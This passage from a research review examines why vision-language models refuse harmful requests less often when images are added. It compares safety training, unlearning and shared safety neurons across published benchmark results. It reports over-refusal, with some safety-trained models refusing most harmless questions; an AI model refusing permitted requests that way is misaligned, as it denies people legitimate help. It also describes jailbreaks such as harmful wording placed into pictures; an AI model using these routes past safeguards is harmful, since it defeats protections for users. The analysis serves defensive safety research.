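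MiniGPT-4 comes closest to an exception. Its developers froze its language model, Vicuna, so any refusal that a correction restores must come from Vicuna's original weights. ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate on phrase pictures from 72.0% to 43.3%, which suggests that those weights are enough for the model to refuse many of the image requests it had answered without the correction. But the rate for text alone was 52.7%, so ShiftDC again did more than undo the effect of the picture.

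Drift correction would be a cleaner test on a frozen model. A researcher could estimate the drift from harmless requests, subtract it from the model's activations on harmful image requests, and compare the resulting ASR with the backbone's ASR on the same requests as text. If the two rates matched, and subtracting random vectors of the same length did not have this effect, the original refusal would have survived and the image input would have blocked it.

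## Does safety training in one modality repair the other?

Safety training with images usually also restores some refusal of harmful text-only requests. Training on text alone is less dependable. It can stop a model from answering harmful requests that come with a picture, but mainly when the harm is clear from the text. In one set of experiments, each kind of training mainly improved safety for the type of input it used. Separate causes for the text and image failures would produce that pattern, but so would safety training that is too narrow.

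### What a one-sided repair would mean

If overwritten weights caused the loss of safety on both text and images, retraining refusal on text should also lower the attack success rate on images, and vice versa.

Suppose that overwritten weights caused the loss of safety on text and unfamiliar inputs caused the loss on images. Safety training on text would repair the weights but leave images unfamiliar, so the attack success rate would fall mostly on text. Safety training on harmful image requests would fix the response to images but might not repair text. The effect on text is less certain because training on images also changes the backbone's weights and could strengthen refusal in general.

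### Each kind of training repaired mainly its own side

Lee and colleagues tried both kinds of training. For images they used VLGuard, a dataset by Zong and colleagues that pairs 2,000 pictures with about 3,000 instructions and answers, including refusals of the harmful instructions. Lee and colleagues mixed these examples into the image instruction data for Llama 2 Chat 7B, so the model learned to handle images and to refuse at the same time.

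For text they switched to Tulu 2 7B because Llama 2 Chat had already been trained on human preferences, which would have obscured the effect of further preference training. Tulu 2 has the same architecture as Llama 2 but had been trained only on example answers. After adapting it to images, they trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They trained one version on SafeRLHF, a text-only set of safety preferences, and another on SPA-VL, whose requests include images.

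The table uses the same measures as their layer-freezing experiment, and all figures are percentages.

| Backbone | Safety training | Text ASR | Multimodal ASR | Over-refusal | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | None | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | VLGuard, mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | VLGuard, afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
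| Tulu 2 | None | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| Tulu 2 | Text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 2 | Image preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

Mixing VLGuard into the training data nearly eliminated harmful answers to image requests but recovered only about 22% of the safety lost on text. Over-refusal and image accuracy hardly changed, so the model had not become safer by refusing everything. Training on text preferences lowered the attack success rate by 23.8 points on text but only 4.6 points on images.

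The pattern also appeared when Lee and colleagues started from Vicuna 7B. Mixing in VLGuard lowered the multimodal ASR from 97.3% to 8.0%, but the text ASR only from 58.7% to 51.1%. Text preferences lowered the text ASR to 47.7%, but the multimodal ASR only to 89.9%.

A lost ability to refuse is unlikely to be the only problem, because a model recovered that ability almost completely for images and still answered 44.8% of harmful text requests. The result for text preferences is a little less clear. Nearly every model without image safety training already scores above 90% on these multimodal tests, so a modest improvement could be hard to detect.

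### Narrow training could look like two causes

Safety training teaches new refusals rather than simply reversing earlier damage, and those refusals may cover only requests that resemble the training examples. If so, a repair can fail to spread from images to text for the same reason it fails to spread from one kind of image to another.

The 3.1% multimodal ASR hides a failure of this kind. Mixing in VLGuard data lowered the ASR to 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench and 0.0% on FigStep, but only to 39.5% on SIUO, which pairs pictures and questions that are harmless alone but unsafe together. SIUO makes up roughly 7% of the average, so its high ASR raises the average only slightly.

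The text results also vary by type of request. Mixing in VLGuard reversed about half of the safety loss on SorryBench's direct requests, lowering the attack success rate from 26.2% to 15.8%, but only a fifth of the loss on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. Because WildJailbreak dominates the text average, part of the apparent gap between images and text comes from the difference between direct and disguised requests.

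This probably explains why Zong and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same safety data. They mixed VLGuard into the training of LLaVA-1.5 7B, and text refusal recovered almost completely. The model's answer rate fell from 6.45% to 0.19% on plain AdvBench requests and from 26.5% to 4.0% on harmful XSTest questions, while it still answered 82.4% of the harmless ones. When AdvBench requests included the line "Absolutely, here's", the rate fell from 78.27% to 10.58%, compared with 69.42% for Vicuna, the model's language backbone. Training on image data therefore taught the model to refuse some text requests that its backbone would answer.

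The mix of training data may also matter. In VLGuard every refusal comes with a picture, whereas LLaVA-1.5's ordinary training data include text-only conversations with helpful answers. A model trained on both at once can learn to refuse only when there is a picture. If it trains on VLGuard alone after its other training, it sees no text-only examples that would discourage it from refusing text requests too.

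### Image safety training that repaired text

Training on VLGuard afterwards brought both rates down to 0.7% in the Llama 2 model, but it also made the model refuse 73.2% of harmless XSTest questions. Part of this may be a return to the original behavior of its backbone, Llama 2 Chat, which Lee and colleagues found refused 68.0% of them. Zong and colleagues measured only 31.6% for the same backbone, so the starting level is uncertain. The increase is clearer in Vicuna, where over-refusal rose from 27.3% in the backbone to 92.8%. Because that model refuses nearly everything, we can learn little from it about how refusal recovers.

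Image accuracy also fell to 42.3%, almost entirely because the score on MME, one of the three benchmarks, dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. Scores on the other two fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the model must have stopped giving usable answers on that benchmark.

Over-refusal on this scale is avoidable. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.6% of harmless XSTest questions. When they added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's data, it answered 80.8% and still refused most of the harmful questions. But the problem persists in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a result in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%.

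Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by averaging weights. They combined the VLGuard-trained model with a version that had received more training on image conversations:

merged weights = 0.4 × safety-trained weights + 0.6 × conversation-trained weights

The merged Llama 2 model had an attack success rate of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, with an image accuracy of 61.6%. For the merged Vicuna model, the attack success rates were 0.8% and 1.1%. Its over-refusal rate was 31.1%, close to the original backbone's, but its image accuracy fell from 61.1% to 49.4%. Every safety example used to train these models included an image, yet the models also regained their refusal of harmful text, without widespread over-refusal.

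The preference training results support the same conclusion. Image preferences lowered Tulu 2's text ASR by 45.2 points, nearly twice as much as text preferences did, and the Vicuna model's by 24.8 points, compared with 11.0 for text preferences. Some of this came from greater caution, since over-refusal rose to 42.0% in Tulu 2 and 57.0% in Vicuna. Even so, if only text training could repair the loss on text, image preferences should not have lowered text ASR more than text preferences did.

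### Unlearning harmful text

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reported that training on text alone was enough to make vision-language models safe with images. They used textual unlearning, which trains the language model to minimise

total loss = −0.5 × L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm measures how badly the model predicts a harmful answer. It has a minus sign, so training makes such answers less likely. L_refuse measures how badly the model predicts a refusal of the same request, such as "I cannot assist with this". L_keep measures how far the model's responses to normal questions have moved from those of the original model.

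The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the normal ones from TruthfulQA, so this training used no images. The researchers updated only the language model, using LoRA, and left the image encoder and projector unchanged. For comparison, they also ran unlearning and ordinary safety fine-tuning on image data. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for LLaVA-1.5 7B, as judged by Llama Guard. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs generic instructions with harmful images, and JailBreakV combines harmful requests with images.

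| Safety training | Harmful text | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning, text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep images | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV images | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Textual unlearning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on images even more than on text. It also cut the ASR of a LLaVA-1.6 model built on Mistral from 54.9% to 2.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces. Unlearning took about 2.2 hours, while training with images took 14 or more. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68%, but the quality score for its TruthfulQA answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31. The tests included no harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they could have missed over-refusal.

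The two fine-tuning rows serve as a control for the argument about separate causes. Training on FigStep's pictures of written requests barely improved safety on JailBreakV, although both use images. Training on the more varied JailBreakV data improved safety on both FigStep and plain text. In these results, the variety of the training examples mattered more than whether they included images.

### Why the text-only results disagree

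The choice of backbone cannot be the whole explanation. Zong and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on text-only safety data but, unlike Chakraborty and colleagues, they found that it made the model safer on text requests and barely helped when the input included an image. The answer rate fell from 6.45% to 0.00% on plain AdvBench requests, but only from 90.4% to 87.0% on FigStep and from 87.46% to 85.13% on harmless pictures with harmful instructions.

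That last result is surprising because the harmful part is in the words. But Zong and colleagues had added 5,000 helpful examples from LLaVA's data, most of which include images, so the model may have learned to refuse harmful text and to keep answering whenever there was a picture. Textual unlearning included no image examples that could teach this distinction.

The training method may explain why safety on images hardly improved in Lee and colleagues' experiments. DPO compares two answers, while unlearning directly suppresses harmful answers and trains a standard refusal. DPO also left Tulu 2 with a text ASR of 40.9%, so it had restored much less refusal that could carry over to images. The lack of images in training and the source of the data don't explain the result, because Lee and colleagues' text preferences also contained no images and came from data closely related to PKU-SafeRLHF.

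The tests differ as well. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, argue that many multimodal benchmarks repeat the picture's harmful content in the written question. They used Llama Guard 3 Vision to judge requests with and without their pictures. Of the JailbreakV requests without added jailbreak wording, it rated 65.36% harmful with the picture and 65.00% also harmful as text alone. The gap was also less than one percentage point in the other three benchmarks they checked. A model can do well on such tests without understanding the pictures.

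They then compared text and image safety training on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on three of these benchmarks, followed by the MM-Vet score for visual reasoning.

| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.07 | 50.61 | 25.32 | 29.82 |
| Fine-tuning, images and text | 81.93 | 99.20 | 95.95 | 25.77 |
| Fine-tuning, text | 95.75 | 96.40 | 99.64 | 30.64 |
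| Unlearning, text | 95.18 | 99.80 | 99.46 | 0.00 |

In this run, textual unlearning damaged the model so badly that it produced repetitive output and scored zero on MM-Vet. Its safe answers are therefore poor evidence that it was refusing. Chakraborty and colleagues did not see this damage in their own version, so it probably depends on the settings. Ordinary fine-tuning on text gives better evidence, because it made the model about as safe without lowering its MM-Vet score.

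Unfamiliar input may still be a cause despite the VLSafe result. The model almost always gave safe answers even though the pictures were as unfamiliar as before, but stronger refusal can outweigh a picture's effect without removing it. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above 0.5. A harmful question scores 1 as text, and a picture lowers the score by 0.8, to 0.2, so the model answers. If text training raises the text score to 2, the same picture still lowers it by 0.8, to 1.2, and the model refuses.

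Safety training on text cannot help in this way when the words of a request contain nothing to refuse. Hu and colleagues therefore built VLSBench, which pairs 2,241 pictures with neutral questions. One example shows drugs and syringes and asks about getting fast results from "this equipment". On this benchmark, training on text alone did worse than training on images and text, though neither made the models reliably safe. The models struggle because both the harm and the vectors are unfamiliar.

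Textual unlearning also cut the ASR to 7.5% on Jailbreak in Pieces, where the instructions are often harmless by themselves (one asks the model to explain how to make the objects in the image), so leaked wording does not explain the whole effect. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that unlearning teaches the model to turn away from harmful content as it writes. In one of their examples, the model began to describe making drug-related items and then declined to help. If so, the method can repair responses to images without making the model better at judging a request before it starts to answer.

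### Training on threatening pictures

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made models safer without showing them any refusals. They generated 700 menacing pictures about AI risk and trained models on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about the pictures, such as what a scene contains. Averaged over three image benchmarks, the ASR fell from 68.7% to 23.8% in LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 38.8% to 14.2% in Qwen3-VL 8B. The models refused no more than 3.5% of ordinary requests.

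They also compared three kinds of training data in four models: the pictures with neutral questions, text-only safety data, and a mixture. Training on the pictures gave the lowest attack success rate in every model, 4 to 7 points below the mixture. The researchers conclude that safety learned in one modality does not transfer to another, because text training changes only the language model, not the visual pathway.

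The paper's method undermines this explanation. It freezes the image encoder and trains only the language model, so training on pictures also leaves the encoder unchanged. The two training sets differ in content as well as modality, since one contains neutral descriptions and the other explicit safety examples. And because all three benchmarks use images, the ablation cannot test whether training on pictures restores refusal of harmful text prompts. It gives only weak evidence that the two losses need separate repairs, and that evidence covers only whether training on text repairs safety on images.

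The main result fits better with the idea that adapted models keep some ability to refuse. Neutral descriptions contain no refusals for a model to copy, so the pictures more likely brought out caution it already had.

### Safety neurons that pictures and words share

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, looked for neurons that respond to harm whether it is in the picture or the words. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network. They scored each neuron by multiplying its average activation by the size of its effect on the layer's output. They then selected the top 10% in each layer for three kinds of request: an unsafe picture with safe words, a safe picture with unsafe words, and a harmless pair. They excluded neurons that also ranked highly for harmless pairs and kept those that ranked highly for both harmful kinds, in English and in at least one other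 language.

Switching off these neurons in Qwen3-VL 8B raised the ASR from 30.7% to 50.4% when the harm was mainly in the picture, and from 19.6% to 51.0% when it was mainly in the words. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed the rates by less than 2.5 points. Accuracy on college-level questions with images barely changed, so the shared neurons seem to matter specifically for safety.

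The researchers then trained only these neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, on English safety examples with images. Across ten languages, the attack success rate fell to 10.0% for harmful pictures and 6.9% for harmful words. Training an equal number of random neurons left the rates at 19.3% and 12.4%. In Gemma 3 4B, training the shared neurons also worked better than training random ones, but the model refused 20 of 218 ordinary requests, up from 4.

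This is evidence against entirely separate refusal mechanisms for harmful pictures and harmful words. It does not cover plain text, because the requests with unsafe words also came with a picture. The closest test of plain text is MultiJail, a set of harmful text prompts. The trained Qwen3-VL's ASR on it fell from 5.1% to 3.2% in English and from 8.6% to 2.2% in Chinese. The English change amounts to about six prompts, so it is only slight evidence that the repair extended to text.

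However, shared neurons are consistent with either cause, because strengthening them could help whether image training had weakened them or an image had failed to activate them.

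## How much of the loss comes from each cause?

Published results differ on how the loss divides between the two causes. In the study by Lee and colleagues, about half of the loss appeared on text and half with images, but in a test that used the same requests throughout, all of it appeared with images. Part of the loss with images probably arises only when changed weights and images act together, so subtraction cannot assign that part to either cause.

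### Why the even split is unreliable

For Llama 2 Chat, the text-side loss of 44.0 points is 51% of the total, and the image-side loss of 41.8 points is 49%.

The text and image requests came from different benchmarks, so the split between the two causes depends on which text benchmark is used in the subtraction. The table shows the split for each text benchmark, with the image score fixed at 96.2%.

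| Text benchmark | Backbone, text | Adapted, text | Text-side loss | Image-side loss | Text-side share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | 6.5 | 26.2 | 19.7 | 70.0 | 22% |
| WildJailbreak | 10.9 | 58.1 | 47.2 | 38.1 | 55% |
| Reported average | 10.4 | 54.4 | 44.0 | 41.8 | 51% |

All three rows describe the same two models. With only SorryBench's direct requests, images would seem to cause almost four fifths of the loss.

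The upper limit of 100% also distorts the split. The text ASR was already 54.4%, so adding images could raise it by at most 45.6 points. Odds, the number of harmful answers for each safe one, have no upper limit. Image training raised the odds on text from 0.12 to 1.19, about tenfold, and images raised them again to 25.3, about 21-fold. Images therefore had the larger effect when measured in odds, even though they added fewer percentage points.

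*Text2VLM* (2025) compared text prompts with multimodal versions of the same prompts and found that LLaVA and VILA models refused fewer of the multimodal ones, especially on medical safety. On the other datasets, the models already handled the text prompts poorly, so here too an image could do little further damage.

The 96.2% may depend heavily on the judge. Lee and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for the public LLaVA-1.5 7B on three image benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. Yang and colleagues, who used a different judge, found 30% to 36% on MM-SafetyBench and 59.0% on FigStep for the LoRA version. The training method is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

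### The same requests throughout

A cleaner comparison keeps the text of each request fixed and changes only the model or the image. Yifan Li's presentation of *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024) makes this comparison for the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, with requests about animals, finance, privacy, self-harm and violence.

| Model and input | ASR |
|---|---|
| Backbone, text | 28.93 |
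| LLaVA-1.5, text | 26.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5, text and blank image | 54.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5, text and harmful image | 68.13 |

LLaVA was 2.8 points safer than its backbone on text, so this comparison shows no loss of safety on text. The percentages fit the 750 requests in HADES, which would make the difference about 21 requests, and that could be chance. LLaVA did worse than its backbone only on requests about animals (22.00% against 17.33%).

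Adding a harmful image raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 42.0 points. A blank image raised it by 28.0 points, so two thirds of the 42-point increase did not depend on what the picture showed.

These results do not rule out forgetting on other requests. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B answered harmful XSTest questions at a rate 17.0 percentage points higher than Vicuna, although they counted any response without a refusal, whether or not its content was harmful.

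Liu and colleagues did not test the backbones, but their results still limit how large the text-side loss can be. An ASR cannot fall below zero, so the text-side loss cannot exceed the adapted model's own ASR on text. The image-side share of the total is therefore at least

(A(changed, image) − A(changed, text)) / A(changed, image)

On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5 7B had an attack success rate of 1.91% with text alone and 61.53% with the picture, so the image-side share of the loss is at least 97%. On a set of jailbreak prompts paired with photographs, the rates were 12.73% and 21.52%, so the share is at least 41%. This minimum is lower because the jailbreak prompts succeeded more often than the VLSafe prompts without a picture, so more of the loss could have occurred on text.

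Adding any image at all again accounted for most of the effect. A blank image raised the ASR on VLSafe to 56.87%, producing 92% of the increase seen with real pictures. On the jailbreak prompts, the blank image raised the ASR slightly more than the photographs did (23.94%).

### Loss that appears only in combination

Even with matched requests, the image-side loss can include damage that shows only when an image is present. The interaction term separates this part:

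interaction = A(changed, image) − A(changed, text) − A(original, image) + A(original, text)

The interaction between the two causes is the safety loss an image causes with the changed weights minus the loss it causes with the original weights. If the interaction is zero, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each cause alone.

Take the same invented numbers as in the explanation of the four cells:

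| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 10% | 30% |
| Changed weights | 40% | 90% |

The interaction is 90 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 30 points, out of a total loss of 80. There are two ways to get from the first cell to the last:

- Change the weights first, then add the image. The weights account for 30 points and the image for 50.
- Add the image first, then change the weights. The image accounts for 20 points and the weights for 60.

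Changed weights cause 38% of the loss if the weights change first and 75% if the images are added first. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the whole interaction counts toward whichever change comes second. The usual text-side and image-side losses are calculated with the weights changed first, so the interaction always counts toward the image-side loss.

Averaging the two orders attributes 45 points of the loss to the weights and 35 to the image. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It treats both causes equally, but it is a convention and does not explain how the model failed.

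An interaction can also result from the scale used to measure it. Suppose that image training and image inputs each multiply the odds of a harmful answer by 36, whether or not the other is present. An ASR of 10% then rises to 80% with either change alone and 99.3% with both. The interaction is −50.7 percentage points, only because the ASR cannot go above 100%, and there is no interaction in the odds. Researchers should therefore check whether an interaction appears on both scales, as it does when the ASR is 10% with neither change, 30% and 40% with one, and 90% with both.

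### A rough estimate of the missing cell

Calculating the interaction requires A(original, image). LLaVA is in the state needed to measure this after its first training stage, when the projector is trained and the backbone is unchanged. But Yang and colleagues measured safety only after instruction tuning, which they say a model needs before it can respond meaningfully to prompts.

MiniGPT-4 is the nearest substitute, since it learns to answer with a frozen Vicuna if its developers' recipe is followed. Yang and colleagues measured an ASR of 55.7% for it on HADES requests with web pictures. These seem to be the same kind of request and picture that Li used, and the two sets of results for LLaVA nearly match (68.3% and 68.13%). Putting MiniGPT-4 in the empty cell gives:

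| | Text | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 28.9% | 55.7% |
| Changed weights | 26.1% | 68.1% |

Adding the picture raises the ASR by 26.8 points on the original weights. Changing the weights lowers it by 2.8 points on text, and the interaction adds 15.2 points, for a total loss of 39.2 points. On these figures, about two thirds of the loss would have occurred without any change to the backbone, and much of the rest required both changed weights and a picture. The interaction also appears when the effects are measured in odds, with the combined effect about twice what the separate effects predict.

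This estimate is fragile because it combines models from two studies. MiniGPT-4 has a different projector, different training data and probably an older Vicuna, any of which could raise or lower its ASR. The text figures are also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues give 26.1% for Vicuna on text, which matches Li's figure for LLaVA without an image rather than the backbone figure. Using 26.1% in both text cells reduces the interaction to 12.4 points.

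A proper test would compare frozen, LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of one backbone, using the same image data and projector design. Each version would receive the same requests as text alone, with a blank image, and with a relevant image. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind. Zong and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same text, but without matched image versions. Li's comparison also includes a LoRA version of LLaVA, so adding a frozen version of the same model would nearly complete the test.

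### How one cause can strengthen the other

A refusal threshold is enough to produce an interaction between the two causes. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above 0.5, and a harmful request scores 1. Changed weights lower the score by 0.3, and so does an image. Either one alone leaves the score at 0.7, so the model still refuses, but together they lower it to 0.4, and the model answers. The whole loss is then interaction, even though neither cause changed how much the other lowered the score.

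Forgetting could also make refusal depend on narrower cues. Before image training, Llama 2 Chat resisted disguised requests almost as well as direct ones, but it did much less well afterwards. Its remaining refusals seem to depend more on obviously harmful wording. If a user moves that wording into a picture, the adapted model may miss it, while the original weights might have detected subtler signs of harm.

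Lee and colleagues did not test this account. A researcher could do so by rewording each harmful request, presenting it both as text and in an image, and recording which versions the model refuses. If the account is right, the model should fail to refuse the same requests when they are reworded as when they are shown as images, and this overlap should grow during image training.

Training can also weaken safety mainly when an image is present. Gemma 3 could already take images before Gulati and Raval fine-tuned it, so their experiment comes close to covering all four combinations of text or image input, before or after training. The model's harmfulness score was near zero before training. After training at rank 128, it was about 30 points higher with images than with text, so the interaction between training and input type is also about 30 points. However, the text and image questions differed,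 and the training data were deliberately harmful, so ordinary image training may not produce an interaction this large.

Unfamiliar inputs could also increase overwriting, if a backbone has to change more to use image vectors that are far from text vectors. Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA's image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other.

The projector complicates the division further because it is part of neither the backbone nor the picture. *SPA-VL* (2024) compared safety training of the language model alone with training the projector as well. The results on AdvBench's text requests were nearly the same, but including the projector consistently improved safety with images. Training the projector may therefore recover some of the safety lost with images. A comparison of original and changed backbones should either keep the projector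 the same or treat it as a third factor.

### Models trained on text and images together

Developers can also train a model on text and images from the start. Such a model has no text-only backbone, so A(original, text) and the text-side loss do not exist. The model learns to handle images before it learns to refuse, so learning to handle images cannot overwrite refusal.

If safety training comes last, no later training can overwrite refusal, so a gap in refusal between text and images would suggest that safety training did not cover images well enough. The model would have learned to process images in general, but not to reliably refuse harmful requests that contain them. If more training follows safety training, it could overwrite refusal.

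*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan et al., 2026) studied this risk in Janus-Pro-7B, which uses one set of weights both to answer questions about images and to generate them. LoRA training in one modality could damage abilities in the other. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth did not prevent the collapse. Constraining the output that was not being trained did, and the model learned the new material equally well.

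One of their training runs greatly improved the model's Welsh while changing the weights by less than 2% and doing no measurable harm to other abilities. The researchers warn that one harmless run does not mean the recipe is safe. They measured general abilities, not refusal. Janus-Pro's shared weights also don't prove that it learned text and images together from the start. The study supports only the narrower point that forgetting between modalities can happen without a separate text backbone.

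Recent models still refuse less often when given images. In the paired test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash each lost almost a third of their refusals. The three models that Guo and colleagues tested had attack success rates above 80% on image requests before correction. Neither study establishes the order in which these models learned text, images and refusal, so we cannot tell from these results whether joint training closes the gap.

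A developer who trains a model on text and images together could divide the loss by cause more easily than one who adapts a text model. A copy saved right after safety training would already accept images, so testing it would fill both cells in the top row, and testing the finished model would fill the other two. Giving both copies the same requests as text and as images would measure the interaction directly, without a substitute such as MiniGPT-4.
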